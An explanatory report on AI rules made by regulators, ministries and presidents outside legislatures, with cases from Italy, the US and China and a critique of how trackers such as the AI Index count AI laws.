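# Binding AI rules made by regulators and ministries instead of legislatures

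## How a binding AI rule can come from outside a legislature

Regulators, ministries and presidents write many of the rules that bind companies making artificial intelligence (AI), without a vote by legislators. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, lists one AI law for China between 2016 and 2025 and 25 for the United States. Yet China requires companies to get a regulator's clearance before opening a chatbot to the public, while the United States has no general federal licence of that kind.

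The survey counts only bills that legislatures passed, so it leaves out China's clearance duty, which comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead regulator for the internet and AI. Anyone who wants to know what an AI company must do in a given country also has to look at several kinds of rule made outside the legislature.

### The forms a rule can take

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and most other binding rules depend on one. A statute can leave the details to a ministry or regulator, and the general rules that body then issues are called delegated rules. A decree is an act of a president, cabinet or minister, often one that fills in what a statute left open. An order decides a single case and binds the company it names. A compulsory filing requires a company to give a regulator prescribed information, sometimes only for the record and sometimes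 as a condition of launching.

The word "regulation" can mislead. It usually refers to a delegated rule in the United States but to a statute in the European Union, because the European Parliament and the Council of member governments pass EU regulations.

| Form | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What happens to someone who ignores it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its terms | Fines, prosecution or lawsuits | The legislature; in many countries a court, on constitutional grounds |
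| Delegated rule | A regulator or ministry, under a statute | Everyone in the class it covers | The penalties in the parent statute | The issuing body, the legislature or a court |
| Decree | A president, cabinet or minister | The public, or only the government's own agencies | Legal penalties, or discipline inside government | A later officeholder, the legislature or a court |
| Order | A regulator or minister deciding one case | The company it names | Fines, sometimes prosecution | The issuing body, or a court on appeal |
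| Compulsory filing | A regulator demands it and the company submits it | Every provider the underlying rule covers | A fine, removal of the service or no lawful launch | Whoever can change the underlying rule |
| Guidance | A regulator | Nobody directly | No penalty for that alone | The regulator; a court can disagree with it |
| Voluntary code | Industry, experts or officials | Nobody by law; signatories promise to follow it | Bad publicity, perhaps closer scrutiny | Its drafters; any signatory can leave |
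| Pledge | A company | Nobody by law | Bad publicity | The company |

Decrees vary more than the other kinds of rule. In Italy, Article 24 of the AI statute, Law 132 of 2025, delegates to the government the task of fitting Italian law to the EU's AI Act. In July 2026 a draft decree under that article, on the powers of national authorities and the use of AI in education, was before Parliament, and the national data-protection authority gave its opinion on the text (Garante Privacy, 2026). Such a decree has the force of a statute once the government adopts it.

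A US president's executive order mostly instructs the president's own agencies, and it binds companies when an agency uses a statute to pass the duty on to them. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a paper that sorts AI regulations by type, still classifies President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 as binding regulation, because the order made developers of advanced models report the computing power they used in training.

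### Binding and non-binding

A rule is binding if someone with legal authority can penalize a person who breaks it. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* makes a similar distinction between "hard law", which comes from government and can be enforced with a fine or an order to stop, and "soft law", which covers national strategies, voluntary guidelines and international declarations. People use the word "regulation" for both the British government's "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", which imposed no legal requirements, and the EU's AI Act, which carries financial penalties. The paper warns that citizens may mistake soft law for hard law and trust products more than they should.

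A company's voluntary promise can also become binding if a regulator makes it mandatory. In April 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, opened a case against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, over weak warnings that its chatbot invents facts. The chatbot had carried a short notice in English, "for reference only" (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek offered to add a permanent banner in Italian telling users to check the answers, translate its terms fully into Italian, and do technical work to reduce invented facts, all within 90 days. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reported that the AGCM closed this case and two like it without finding an infringement or imposing a fine, but made the companies' commitments mandatory, so DeepSeek can no longer drop them at will.

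### One order, from statute to penalty

On 30 January 2025, nine weeks before the AGCM opened its case against the same company, the Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had blocked DeepSeek, which millions of people had downloaded within days (Garante Privacy, *Artificial Intelligence*, press release, 2025).

The legal basis for the block was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law. It applies to companies outside Europe that offer services to people in Europe, and Article 58(2)(f) lets national authorities limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. On 28 January the Garante sent DeepSeek's two companies a request for information. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that European law did not apply to them.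 The Garante found that the app was gone from the stores, but the website still worked and people with accounts could still log in.

In its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), Garante Privacy concluded that DeepSeek was plainly serving people in Italy and listed its breaches. The privacy policy existed only in English and did not give the legal basis for each use of data. DeepSeek stored the data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires. It also had no representative in the EU and had not properly answered the authority's questions. The Garante ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy, and kept its investigation open.

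If the companies ignore the order, they risk a criminal penalty under Italy's data-protection code and GDPR fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They could challenge it in an ordinary court within 30 days, or 60 if the claimant lives abroad. The order is binding because a statute gives the regulator the power to issue it and penalties enforce it. None of its legal grounds is specific to AI, so the Garante could have written nearly the same order against a Chinese dating app, and a list of Italian AI laws would not include such an order.

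### Where the chain breaks

The Garante had no power to make internet providers enforce its DeepSeek order. Article 58 covers companies that process personal data, but not the internet providers that could cut off a website. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* (Il Sole 24 Ore) that the Garante wrote to an association of Italian providers to point out the breach but did not ask for a block, because no Italian law would have supported the request. Italian law does oblige providers to block pirated material and illegal betting. The association said it was open to talks but did not block the site.

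The order was valid, but its enforcement was patchy. DeepSeek withdrew the app before the order came out, so the order did not cause the withdrawal, though the Garante's questions may have. It is hard to establish how much of the ban remains. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (March 2026) described the ban as continuing and DeepSeek as effectively shut out of the Italian market. *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations*, from the consumer advice network ECC-Net Italia, reports that the service returned after DeepSeek took corrective measures. The AGCM's decision of December 2025 is the best evidence on access, and it is hard to reconcile with "shut out". It describes the web chat as open to Italy since November 2023, and DeepSeek's promise of a banner in Italian also suggests that it had users there.

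A regulator can also exceed the limits of a power it holds. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, €15 million for GDPR breaches that included training its models without first identifying a legal basis. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority of the member state where a company has its main or only European establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish authority recognised on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante had opened its case. The Garante argued that it could still act on breaches completed before that date. In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court held that the Garante had opened the case lawfully but should have passed it to the Irish authority as soon as the recognition came through, and so no longer had the competence to impose the fine in November 2024.

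The court relied heavily on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The judge described the opinion as both soft law and authoritative guidance in the same passage. No company risks a fine just for disregarding the opinion, but it helped overturn a €15 million penalty, which is a good reason not to ignore guidance.

Some of what the Garante achieved did not depend on the fine. In March 2023 it temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data. Cross-Border Data Forum credits the ban with getting OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks. OpenAI made these changes years before a court reviewed the fine.

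Regulators also disagree with each other about the limits of their authority. When the AGCM consulted the communications regulator, AGCom, on its DeepSeek case, AGCom declined to give an opinion and claimed the matter for itself, arguing that DeepSeek works as a search engine and falls under the EU's Digital Services Act. AGCM replied that users can leave DeepSeek's search button off. Its staff typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek said it was well and asked how they were.

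Finally, whoever issued a rule can withdraw it. Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duty lasted until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, without needing a vote in Congress.

### Why legislatures delegate, and what critics say

The classic argument for delegation is expertise. James Landis, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *The Administrative Process* (1938) that regulating a modern industry takes the continuous attention of specialists, which neither legislatures nor courts can supply. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran developed this into a testable theory in *Delegating Powers* (1999), in which legislators weigh the effort of writing the details themselves against the risk that an agency will do something they dislike. The theory predicts that Congress will delegate more when policy is technically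 uncertain and less when the other party holds the presidency. Epstein and O'Halloran found both patterns in postwar American statutes.

AI belongs to the technically uncertain group, and it changes quickly. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, warned in 2023 that a fixed, all-purpose AI statute was unlikely to hold up unless the legislature could keep amending it. A legislature that cannot do so has to leave the updates to another body.

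The oldest objection to such rules concerns who has the right to make law. John Locke held in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that the people give a legislature the power "to make laws, and not to make legislators", so it cannot pass that power on. Few modern states follow Locke strictly. Theodore Lowi made a more practical objection in *The End of Liberalism* (1969), arguing that when Congress hands over power without clear standards, agencies and organised interests settle the law's meaning through bargaining. The Carnegie Endowment saw a related problem in China's algorithm rules, some of which were so vague that officials could demand almost any change from a company.

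In the best-known reply, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators need not monitor their agencies directly, because they can set up "fire alarms", procedures through which affected people complain to them, to the agency or to a court. OpenAI used one successfully in Rome. These procedures favour parties who know that a rule has hurt them and can pay lawyers, and a chatbot's users often lack both the knowledge and the money.

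Critics also object that these rules are easy to reverse. The Carnegie Endowment gave the example of US requirements to explain credit decisions made with algorithms, which changed between the Trump and Biden administrations. How easily a rule can be reversed depends on its form. To repeal a delegated rule, a US agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will survive in court, but a president can revoke an executive order by signing another. Skipping the legislature makes rules both faster to adopt and easier to reverse, and it is hard to get the first effect without the second.

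### Frontier AI and compute thresholds

Some of these rules apply to any chatbot, and others only to developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next, which is awkward for rule-makers, who need to know in advance whom a rule covers.

Many AI rules use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is a number of operations above which extra duties apply. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25, and Executive Order 14110 set it at 10^26. Running at full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would together perform 10^19 a second, reaching 10^25 in about twelve days and 10^26 in about 116 days.

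Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, while tests of the finished model have to wait until training ends. But compute is only a proxy for capability. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, so a threshold that once covered every frontier model begins to miss some. If the threshold is written into a statute, the legislature has to vote again to correct it, unless it has given someone else the power to do so.

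## How trackers count AI laws

The AI Index's totals of one law for China and 25 for the United States come from a bar chart of AI bills passed in G20 countries between 2016 and 2025. Stanford HAI made the chart with data from Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital policy around the world. South Korea has 17 laws, France and Japan 10 each, Italy 9, the United Kingdom 6, Germany and Russia 5 each, Brazil 3, Australia 2, and Argentina, Canada, China and India one each. The total is 96 laws, 11 of them from 2025. The text beside the chart groups Russia with Saudi Arabia as countries that passed "very few, if any" AI laws, although the chart shows as many for Russia as for Germany.

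### What the chart leaves out

The European Union is a G20 member in its own right, but it has no bar in the chart. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) republishes the figures for a general audience, and its data file lists 18 countries, omitting both the EU and Indonesia. The EU's AI Act applies directly in member states without a vote in their parliaments, so the French, German and Italian totals presumably do not include it either.

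The American total in the G20 chart leaves out state laws, which Stanford HAI counts separately (150 in 2025 alone). The chart therefore omits California's SB 53, which requires developers of large AI models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. It also omits the AI Act. Both are among the most important statutes for frontier developers, and the AI Index lists both in its timeline of the year's news.

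Stanford HAI counts one AI law for China but does not name it. My best guess is the amendment to the Cybersecurity Law passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress in October 2025, which added an article on AI. That article mostly commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening safety oversight. Whichever law Stanford HAI counted, the clearance duty for chatbots does not come from it.

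### How a text gets into the count

An appendix to the 2026 edition describes the search. A browser agent (an AI model that operates a web browser by itself) visits a fixed list of legislative websites, searches each for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "algorithm" in the local language, and collects the pages that look like legislation. Google's Gemini model then reads each text and decides whether it is AI legislation and what type of document it is, such as primary legislation, secondary regulation, a strategy or an executive order. On a second reading, it records details such as the sectors covered, the agency in charge and the bill number, which helps remove duplicates. Finally, the model copies out the passages that support its decisions, and the team at Stanford HAI checks every included law by hand.

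The manual check can remove a text that Gemini wrongly included, but it cannot recover one that the agent never found or that Gemini excluded. The appendix gives no error rate for either kind of miss.

A Chinese ministry rule can drop out of the count at two points. The agent visits legislative websites, but Chinese ministries publish rules on their own sites. If the agent did find a rule, Gemini would presumably label it secondary regulation, and the chart would leave it out because it counts only bills.

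### Two editions, two rankings

The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), used a simpler method on many more countries. The team searched the legal databases of 114 countries, plus Hong Kong and Macao, for laws containing the term "artificial intelligence" and found 204 in 39 countries. For the countries in both charts, the totals compare as follows.

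| Country | 2025 edition (laws from 2016 to 2024) | 2026 edition (laws from 2016 to 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |

The 2026 edition covers one more year than the earlier one, so a country's total should fall only if it repealed something. But Russia's total fell by 15 laws and China's by three, while Japan's rose by six in a single year. A footnote warns that the numbers may differ because the method changed, which means that much of a country's position in the ranking depends on how Stanford HAI searched. The gap between the two editions is small for most countries in the table, but for Russia, Japan and China it is large enough to change what a reader would conclude about them.

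The 2025 edition also counted some measures that are not statutes. One of its sample laws is a Belgian royal decree that set up a committee to advise the government on AI and puts no duty on any AI company. The team found it in Belgium's online collection of legislation, which holds decrees alongside statutes. For China, the team searched the database of the National People's Congress, which does not include ministry rules, so the count left out a rule that can keep a chatbot off the market. This difference in sources may help explain why Belgium (18 laws) and Portugal (20) ranked so high, since Portugal's official gazette also prints government decrees.

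Searching for a term also finds statutes that have little to do with regulating AI. The French example in the 2025 edition is a law on access to cultural works, which mentions AI as a tool the media regulator can use to detect online piracy.

### The Chinese rules in Digital Policy Alert's database

Digital Policy Alert had a record of the missing Chinese rules. Besides the search it ran for the AI Index, it keeps a broader database of policy and enforcement in more than 50 markets. Each entry records which authority acted and what changed, according to *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025).

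Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) covers a notice of 13 May 2026 in which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) listed 72 newly filed generative AI services and 49 newly registered applications. The entry puts the notice under "Authorisation, registration and licensing" and lists the branch of government as "executive". The tracker's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* (2026), which covers rules on chatbots that behave like people, also lists the branch as "executive". The CAC and four other authorities adopted those rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

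The AI Index's figure for China is low because Stanford HAI chose to count bills. The data supplier knew about China's ministry rules and had already sorted them by branch of government.

Counting the entries in this database would still not give the number of rules. The CAC's filing notices form a single timeline of seven events dated between December 2024 and May 2026, all resulting from the same duty. The database also assigns each event a policy stage, and it marks six of the seven as "under investigation" or something similar, although the CAC had finished processing the filings it was announcing. Someone who filtered the database for rules in force could easily miss the whole series.

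### The separate count of American regulations

The AI Index counts rules made outside the legislature only for the United States. A separate chart shows US federal "AI-related regulations" rising from one in 2016 to 58 in 2025. The Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House, issued 28 of the 58. The index has no such chart for China, South Korea or any other country. Stanford HAI does not add the US regulations to its count of US laws.

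The team found the regulations by searching the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for "artificial intelligence". The journal publishes material from more than 436 agencies, and the search returns very different kinds of documents. The team's 2026 edition describes seven of the 2025 regulations. Two are agency rules that bind companies: a Commerce Department rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights, and a Justice Department rule restricting transfers of Americans' sensitive data to certain countries. The other five are executive orders, including one on AI education in schools.

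Another of the five, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", told agencies to suspend or rescind actions taken under President Biden's order on AI. It adds one to the count, just as a new restriction would. The Commerce Department's export rule also adds one, although the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The chart measures how many documents the government issued in a year, not how many rules a company had to follow at the end of it.

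The 2025 edition reported 59 regulations for 2024, more than double the 25 for 2023. By these counts, there were almost exactly as many AI regulations in 2025, when Washington turned towards deregulation, as in 2024.

### Trackers that include agency rules

Other trackers try to cover more than statutes. One of the most careful is AGORA, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built with researchers at Purdue University. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, defines AGORA's scope as laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that directly and substantively address AI. The archive excludes documents that mention AI only in passing and the explanatory text that accompanies new rules in the Federal Register, so it probably omits some documents that a keyword search would find.

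AGORA also leaves out general laws, even ones that apply to AI. It excludes the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 but includes any regulation or guidance document that applies the act to discriminatory AI. By the same logic, the GDPR would be out of scope, and the Garante's DeepSeek order would be a hard case. Arnold and colleagues defend the exclusion on practical grounds, because the set of older laws that might bear on AI is "potentially unbounded" and people can disagree about whether a particular law applies.

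The two trackers also count items differently. Congress passes a large defence bill every year, the National Defense Authorization Act, with AI provisions scattered through it. The AI Index counts each of these acts once, and warns that this understates the amount of policymaking. AGORA splits each act into separate entries for its AI provisions. Both choices are reasonable, but they can give very different totals for the same Congress.

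Human annotators read each AGORA document in full and decide which of 77 codes apply, covering the risks, harms, policy tools, incentives and sectors it addresses. A second annotator reviews the result. To test the method, the team gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators and got an average agreement score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. None of the five groups of codes directly covers whether a document is legally binding. The closest is the group on incentives for compliance, which includes both fines and subsidies.

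AGORA's main weakness for comparing countries is its coverage. In July 2024, US federal laws and regulations, or sections of them, made up 140 of its 168 fully annotated documents. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the collection leans towards the United States and English-language documents. A low count for China in AGORA would therefore reflect the annotators' workload more than the number of Chinese rules.

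The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a Policy Navigator that covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Governments can add their own entries through a national contact point, and OECD analysts can then update them. One entry, OECD's *Digital Government Regulatory Framework* (2025), describes how to align a government's own digital policies, standards and guidelines with each other. It does not appear to require anything of AI companies. A collection like this is useful for finding out what a government says it is doing, but the number of entries per country probably depends partly on how active the contact point is.

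### Scoring laws instead of counting them

*AI legislation*, by the consumer technology review website Comparitech, ranks 178 countries by a score out of 14. An enacted national AI law earns two points and a proposed one earns one. Further points go to laws that protect children, restrict deepfakes, set up a regulator, provide for fines, and so on through 11 criteria. None of the criteria covers whether a company needs permission to launch a model, or whether extra duties apply above a compute threshold.

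The United States ranks first in the chart in Stanford HAI's AI Index but scores 4 out of 14 in Comparitech's ranking, and Comparitech states that the country has no federal AI legislation. The two trackers disagree mostly because they define AI laws differently. The AI Index counts any federal act on AI, including the Take It Down Act on intimate images and deepfakes, while Comparitech looks for a broad national AI law. The AI Index's chart also omits the EU's AI Act, but Comparitech credits it to all 27 member states, which therefore fill the top of its ranking with 12 or 13 points each.

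Comparitech describes its subject as AI legislation and does not say whether agency rules qualify. However, it calls China's ministry rules "current AI laws" and cites one of them, the 2023 measures on generative AI, for protecting minors. Its section on deepfakes also lists a Chinese ministry rule on synthetic content under the EU heading. Mistakes like this make the scores a weak basis for close comparison.

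The *Codebook IPDD Database* from Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, which covers 1,454 laws and policies on digital development from 186 jurisdictions, makes a firmer distinction. It defines a law as a binding rule from a national legislature, and a policy as a statement of intent or course of action that a ministry or agency may issue and that is "not always legally binding". This distinction is awkward because a Chinese ministry rule backed by penalties would have to go in the same category as a strategy paper.

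| Tracker | Coverage | Agency rules | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | 114 countries | Mostly excluded, with at least one decree included | Not recorded |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | G20 countries, without the EU | Excluded | Not recorded |
| Stanford HAI, US regulations | United States only | Included, together with executive orders | Not recorded |
| Digital Policy Alert | More than 50 markets | Included, with the branch of government | Recorded, with a filter |
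| Arnold and colleagues (AGORA) | Mostly US federal documents in 2024 | Included | Only indirectly, through codes for incentives |
| OECD | More than 80 jurisdictions and organisations | Included | Binding and non-binding entries side by side |
| Comparitech | 178 countries | Unclear, though some Chinese ones count | One point for fines or punishments |
| HBKU | 186 jurisdictions | Included, but as "policies" | Tied to whether a legislature made the rule |

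### The case for counting statutes

Trackers still have good reasons to count statutes. Legislatures publish what they pass, with a date and usually a number, so two researchers can check whether they have counted the same law. Most countries have a single national legislature but dozens of bodies that can issue rules. Executive rules are also issued and withdrawn faster, as the American export rule was, so a list of statutes goes out of date more slowly. A researcher who counts statutes also does not have to judge, case by case and in many languages, whether a ministry's notice is binding or advisory.

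Stanford HAI cautions that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones, and Our World in Data repeats the point next to its own chart. But neither warning would lead a reader to suspect that the counts leave out China's main AI rules. A reader who sees a "1" for China would most likely conclude that it has one law, perhaps an important one.

Statutes are binding in form, but many AI statutes bind mainly the government. Japan's AI act, one of the laws the 2026 edition describes, sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national AI plan. The act counts the same as a law with fines for developers.

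### The missing number

No tracker publishes the share of each country's binding AI rules that come from the executive instead of the legislature, though that share would be the most useful figure for judging this problem. Digital Policy Alert comes closest, because its database records the branch of government and lets users filter for binding policies. To calculate the share from its data, someone would still have to merge the separate events that belong to one rule, exclude notices that only report how a regulator applied a rule, and decide whether an executive order that instructs agencies binds anyone else.

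The AI Index's 2025 edition lists 4 AI-related laws passed by the US Congress in 2024 and 59 AI-related regulations issued by the executive, which puts the executive's share at roughly 94%. The true share of binding rules could be quite different, since the 59 include executive orders and the 4 include laws that place no duties on companies. Even a rough estimate isn't possible for China, because the AI Index has no count of Chinese ministry rules to compare with the one Chinese law it lists.

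## China's ministry rules on algorithms and generative AI

China's legislature has passed general statutes on cybersecurity and data, and ministries have used them to write the rules that a chatbot company must follow. Most of these rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), usually together with other ministries.

### Where a ministry rule ranks

China's Legislation Law ranks the constitution first, followed by laws passed by the National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee, administrative regulations from the State Council (China's cabinet), and departmental rules from ministry-level bodies. Ministries also publish notices and similar papers, known as normative documents, which rank below departmental rules and cannot create penalties.

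Article 91 of the Legislation Law requires departmental rules to carry out a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without such a basis, a ministry cannot reduce the rights of citizens and companies, add to their duties or expand its own powers.

This limit is strict on paper, but the parent statutes are broad. The CAC's AI rules typically cite the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to stop the spread of prohibited information, and the CAC can derive from this a duty to filter chatbot output. The Personal Information Protection Law is more direct, since Article 62 requires the CAC to coordinate special data-protection rules for AI.

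The CAC is an unusual body to hold this power because it is also an office of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The State Council authorised it to regulate online content in 2014, but at the time the Legislation Law gave rule-making power only to ministries and agencies of the State Council. A 2023 amendment added "bodies prescribed by law", which gives the CAC a firmer legal basis for its rules. When a subject falls under several ministries, Article 92 of the law requires them to ask the State Council for a regulation or issue the rule together, which is why so many AI rules have four or more signatories.

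The limits on fines come from the Administrative Penalty Law and a 2021 State Council notice. Where no law or State Council regulation already covers the conduct, a departmental rule can set a fine of at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). The limit rises to 200,000 yuan if the breach endangers life, health or financial security and causes actual harm. Anything higher needs the State Council's approval.

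Under the Administrative Licensing Law of 2003, a departmental rule also cannot create a licence. That may be one reason the clearance a company needs before it opens a chatbot to the public is officially called a filing.

### Who can strike a rule down

Under a procedure called "recording and review", other bodies send their rules to the legislature, whose staff check them against the constitution and national laws. The NPC Standing Committee receives State Council regulations, local regulations and judicial interpretations. Ministries must send their departmental rules to the State Council within 30 days of publication, so the legislature's procedure covers those rules only indirectly.

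Citizens and companies can ask the State Council to review a ministry rule that they think conflicts with a law, and the State Council can change or annul the rule. If they write to the Standing Committee's staff instead, the staff can pass the complaint on. So the State Council, China's cabinet, usually checks its own ministries.

Courts have a smaller role. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, judges apply laws and State Council regulations but only "refer to" departmental rules. If a Chinese company sued over a fine, as OpenAI did in Rome, the judge could decline to rely on a rule that conflicts with a statute but could not annul it.

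### The rules in order

| Subject | Issued by | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | CAC and the ministries for industry, public security and market regulation | In force 1 March 2022 |
| Deep synthesis, including deepfakes | CAC and the ministries for industry and public security | In force 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI services | CAC and six other bodies | In force 15 August 2023 |
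| Labels on AI-generated content | CAC, the industry and public security ministries, and the broadcasting regulator | In force 1 September 2025 |
| Ethics review | Several regulators together | Issued 20 March 2026 |
| Human-like interaction services | CAC, the state planning commission and three ministries | In force 15 July 2026 |

The recommendation rules cover the software that decides what people see in a news feed or online shop. Article 17 lets users switch off recommendations based on their personal profile. Article 20 requires platforms that use algorithms to assign work, such as food-delivery apps, to protect workers' pay and rest. Article 21 bans unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits. Of the first three sets of rules, only the recommendation rules set their own fine, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

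Deep synthesis is the Chinese regulators' term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Article 14 of the 2022 provisions requires services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to get the separate consent of the person concerned. Article 17 requires a visible label on results that could mislead the public, such as a synthetic voice or a swapped face.

The generative AI measures extended these duties to chatbots. Under Article 4, providers must uphold "core socialist values," keep their services from producing content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, prevent discrimination, and respect intellectual property. If illegal content appears, the provider must, under Article 14, stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities.

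The 2025 labelling measures clarify requirements that earlier rules left vague. They require one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata that software can read. Under Article 6, social media platforms must tell viewers that a file is AI-made if its metadata identifies it as such. If only the uploader says it is AI-made, the platform describes it as possibly AI-made, and if the platform only detects traces of generation, it describes the file as suspected AI-made. The CAC issued these measures by notice, so they are a normative document and cannot set penalties. Regulators have to punish breaches under other laws and rules.

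The ethics measures apply earlier, during research, so they cover even systems that never reach the market. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee and review the work, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Some high-risk work that affects human behaviour, emotions or health also needs review by outside experts.

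The newest rules cover AI companions. Zhao explains in *China's new AI rules* that they were added because the earlier measures concentrated on content, algorithms and data, and offered little guidance on emotional dependence or on AI agents that act with limited human supervision. The companion rules exclude customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools, which do not offer continuing emotional interaction.

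The rules impose unusually specific duties on the services they do cover. Article 14 bans virtual partners and virtual family members for anyone under 18. Article 18 requires the service to show users a reminder after two hours of continuous use. If a user appears suicidal, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Companies must assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and app stores must check that they have done so.

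Serious breaches bring fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) where a breach endangers life and health and causes harm. Both maximums are the highest the State Council lets ministries set on their own authority. A large company would probably worry more about an order to suspend the service, which the same rules allow.

### How the generative AI measures changed

The CAC published its first draft of the generative AI measures on 11 April 2023, the day Alibaba presented its own chatbot and less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The public had until 10 May to comment, a period of 30 days, which is the normal minimum under the State Council's regulations on how ministries make rules. Seven bodies issued the final text in July, and it took effect on 15 August.

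| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Services to the public in China, with an express exclusion for everyone else |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective steps to improve its quality |
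| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model, with no deadline |
| Security assessment and filing | Every provider, before serving the public | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines in the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The draft's demand for true output would have been impossible to meet, since language models produce text by predicting likely continuations and sometimes invent facts. Guaranteeing that all training data is true would have been no easier, because a large model learns from billions of web pages, including fiction and mistakes. The final text replaced both requirements with a duty to make an effort, which a company can fulfil and a regulator can check.

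The most important provision is the exclusion in Article 2, which exempts companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A bank can run a model for its own staff without filing it, and a laboratory can train and test a model for years before the measures apply. The draft also mentioned services to the public, but its reference to "developing" products could be read to cover research. The final measures regulate the public launch, which suits the CAC because its main job is policing what people read online. But this leaves a gap in controlling dangerous capabilities, because a powerful model could do harm inside the company that built it.

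The CAC did not publish the public comments, so it is hard to know how much of this they caused. Some of the softer wording probably came from bargaining between ministries, because the CAC issued the draft alone, but the final text also carries the names of the state planning commission and the science ministry, which promote the AI industry. The final text also added a promise to give equal weight to development and security, as well as articles supporting domestic chips and shared computing power, which read more like industrial policy than content control.

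The CAC kept its requirements on political content, including the duty to uphold core socialist values and the principle that the provider is legally responsible as the producer of what its model generates.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Regulators mostly report enforcement in totals. In April 2025 the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI, with targets including unfiled services, "one-click undressing" tools and missing labels. In June it reported that officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and acted against about 3,700 accounts. These figures show that the CAC acts often, but not how many companies paid fines or which articles they broke.

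Officials do much of this work without imposing a formal penalty. Under Article 29 of the companion rules, they can summon a company's legal representative or senior manager for an interview when a service poses significant safety risks. Latham & Watkins note that the company must then fix the problem and cooperate with inspections. An interview does not produce a decision that the company could easily challenge in court.

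The heaviest penalty in a named case came from a statute, the Criminal Law. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai's Xuhui district convicted two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene material for profit, because the app had generated sexual conversations for paying users. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. An appeal court heard the case in January 2026. No ministry could have created the offence, since the Legislation Law reserves crimes and prison terms for the legislature. But the CAC's content rules also require providers of apps like Alien Chat to prevent the same output.

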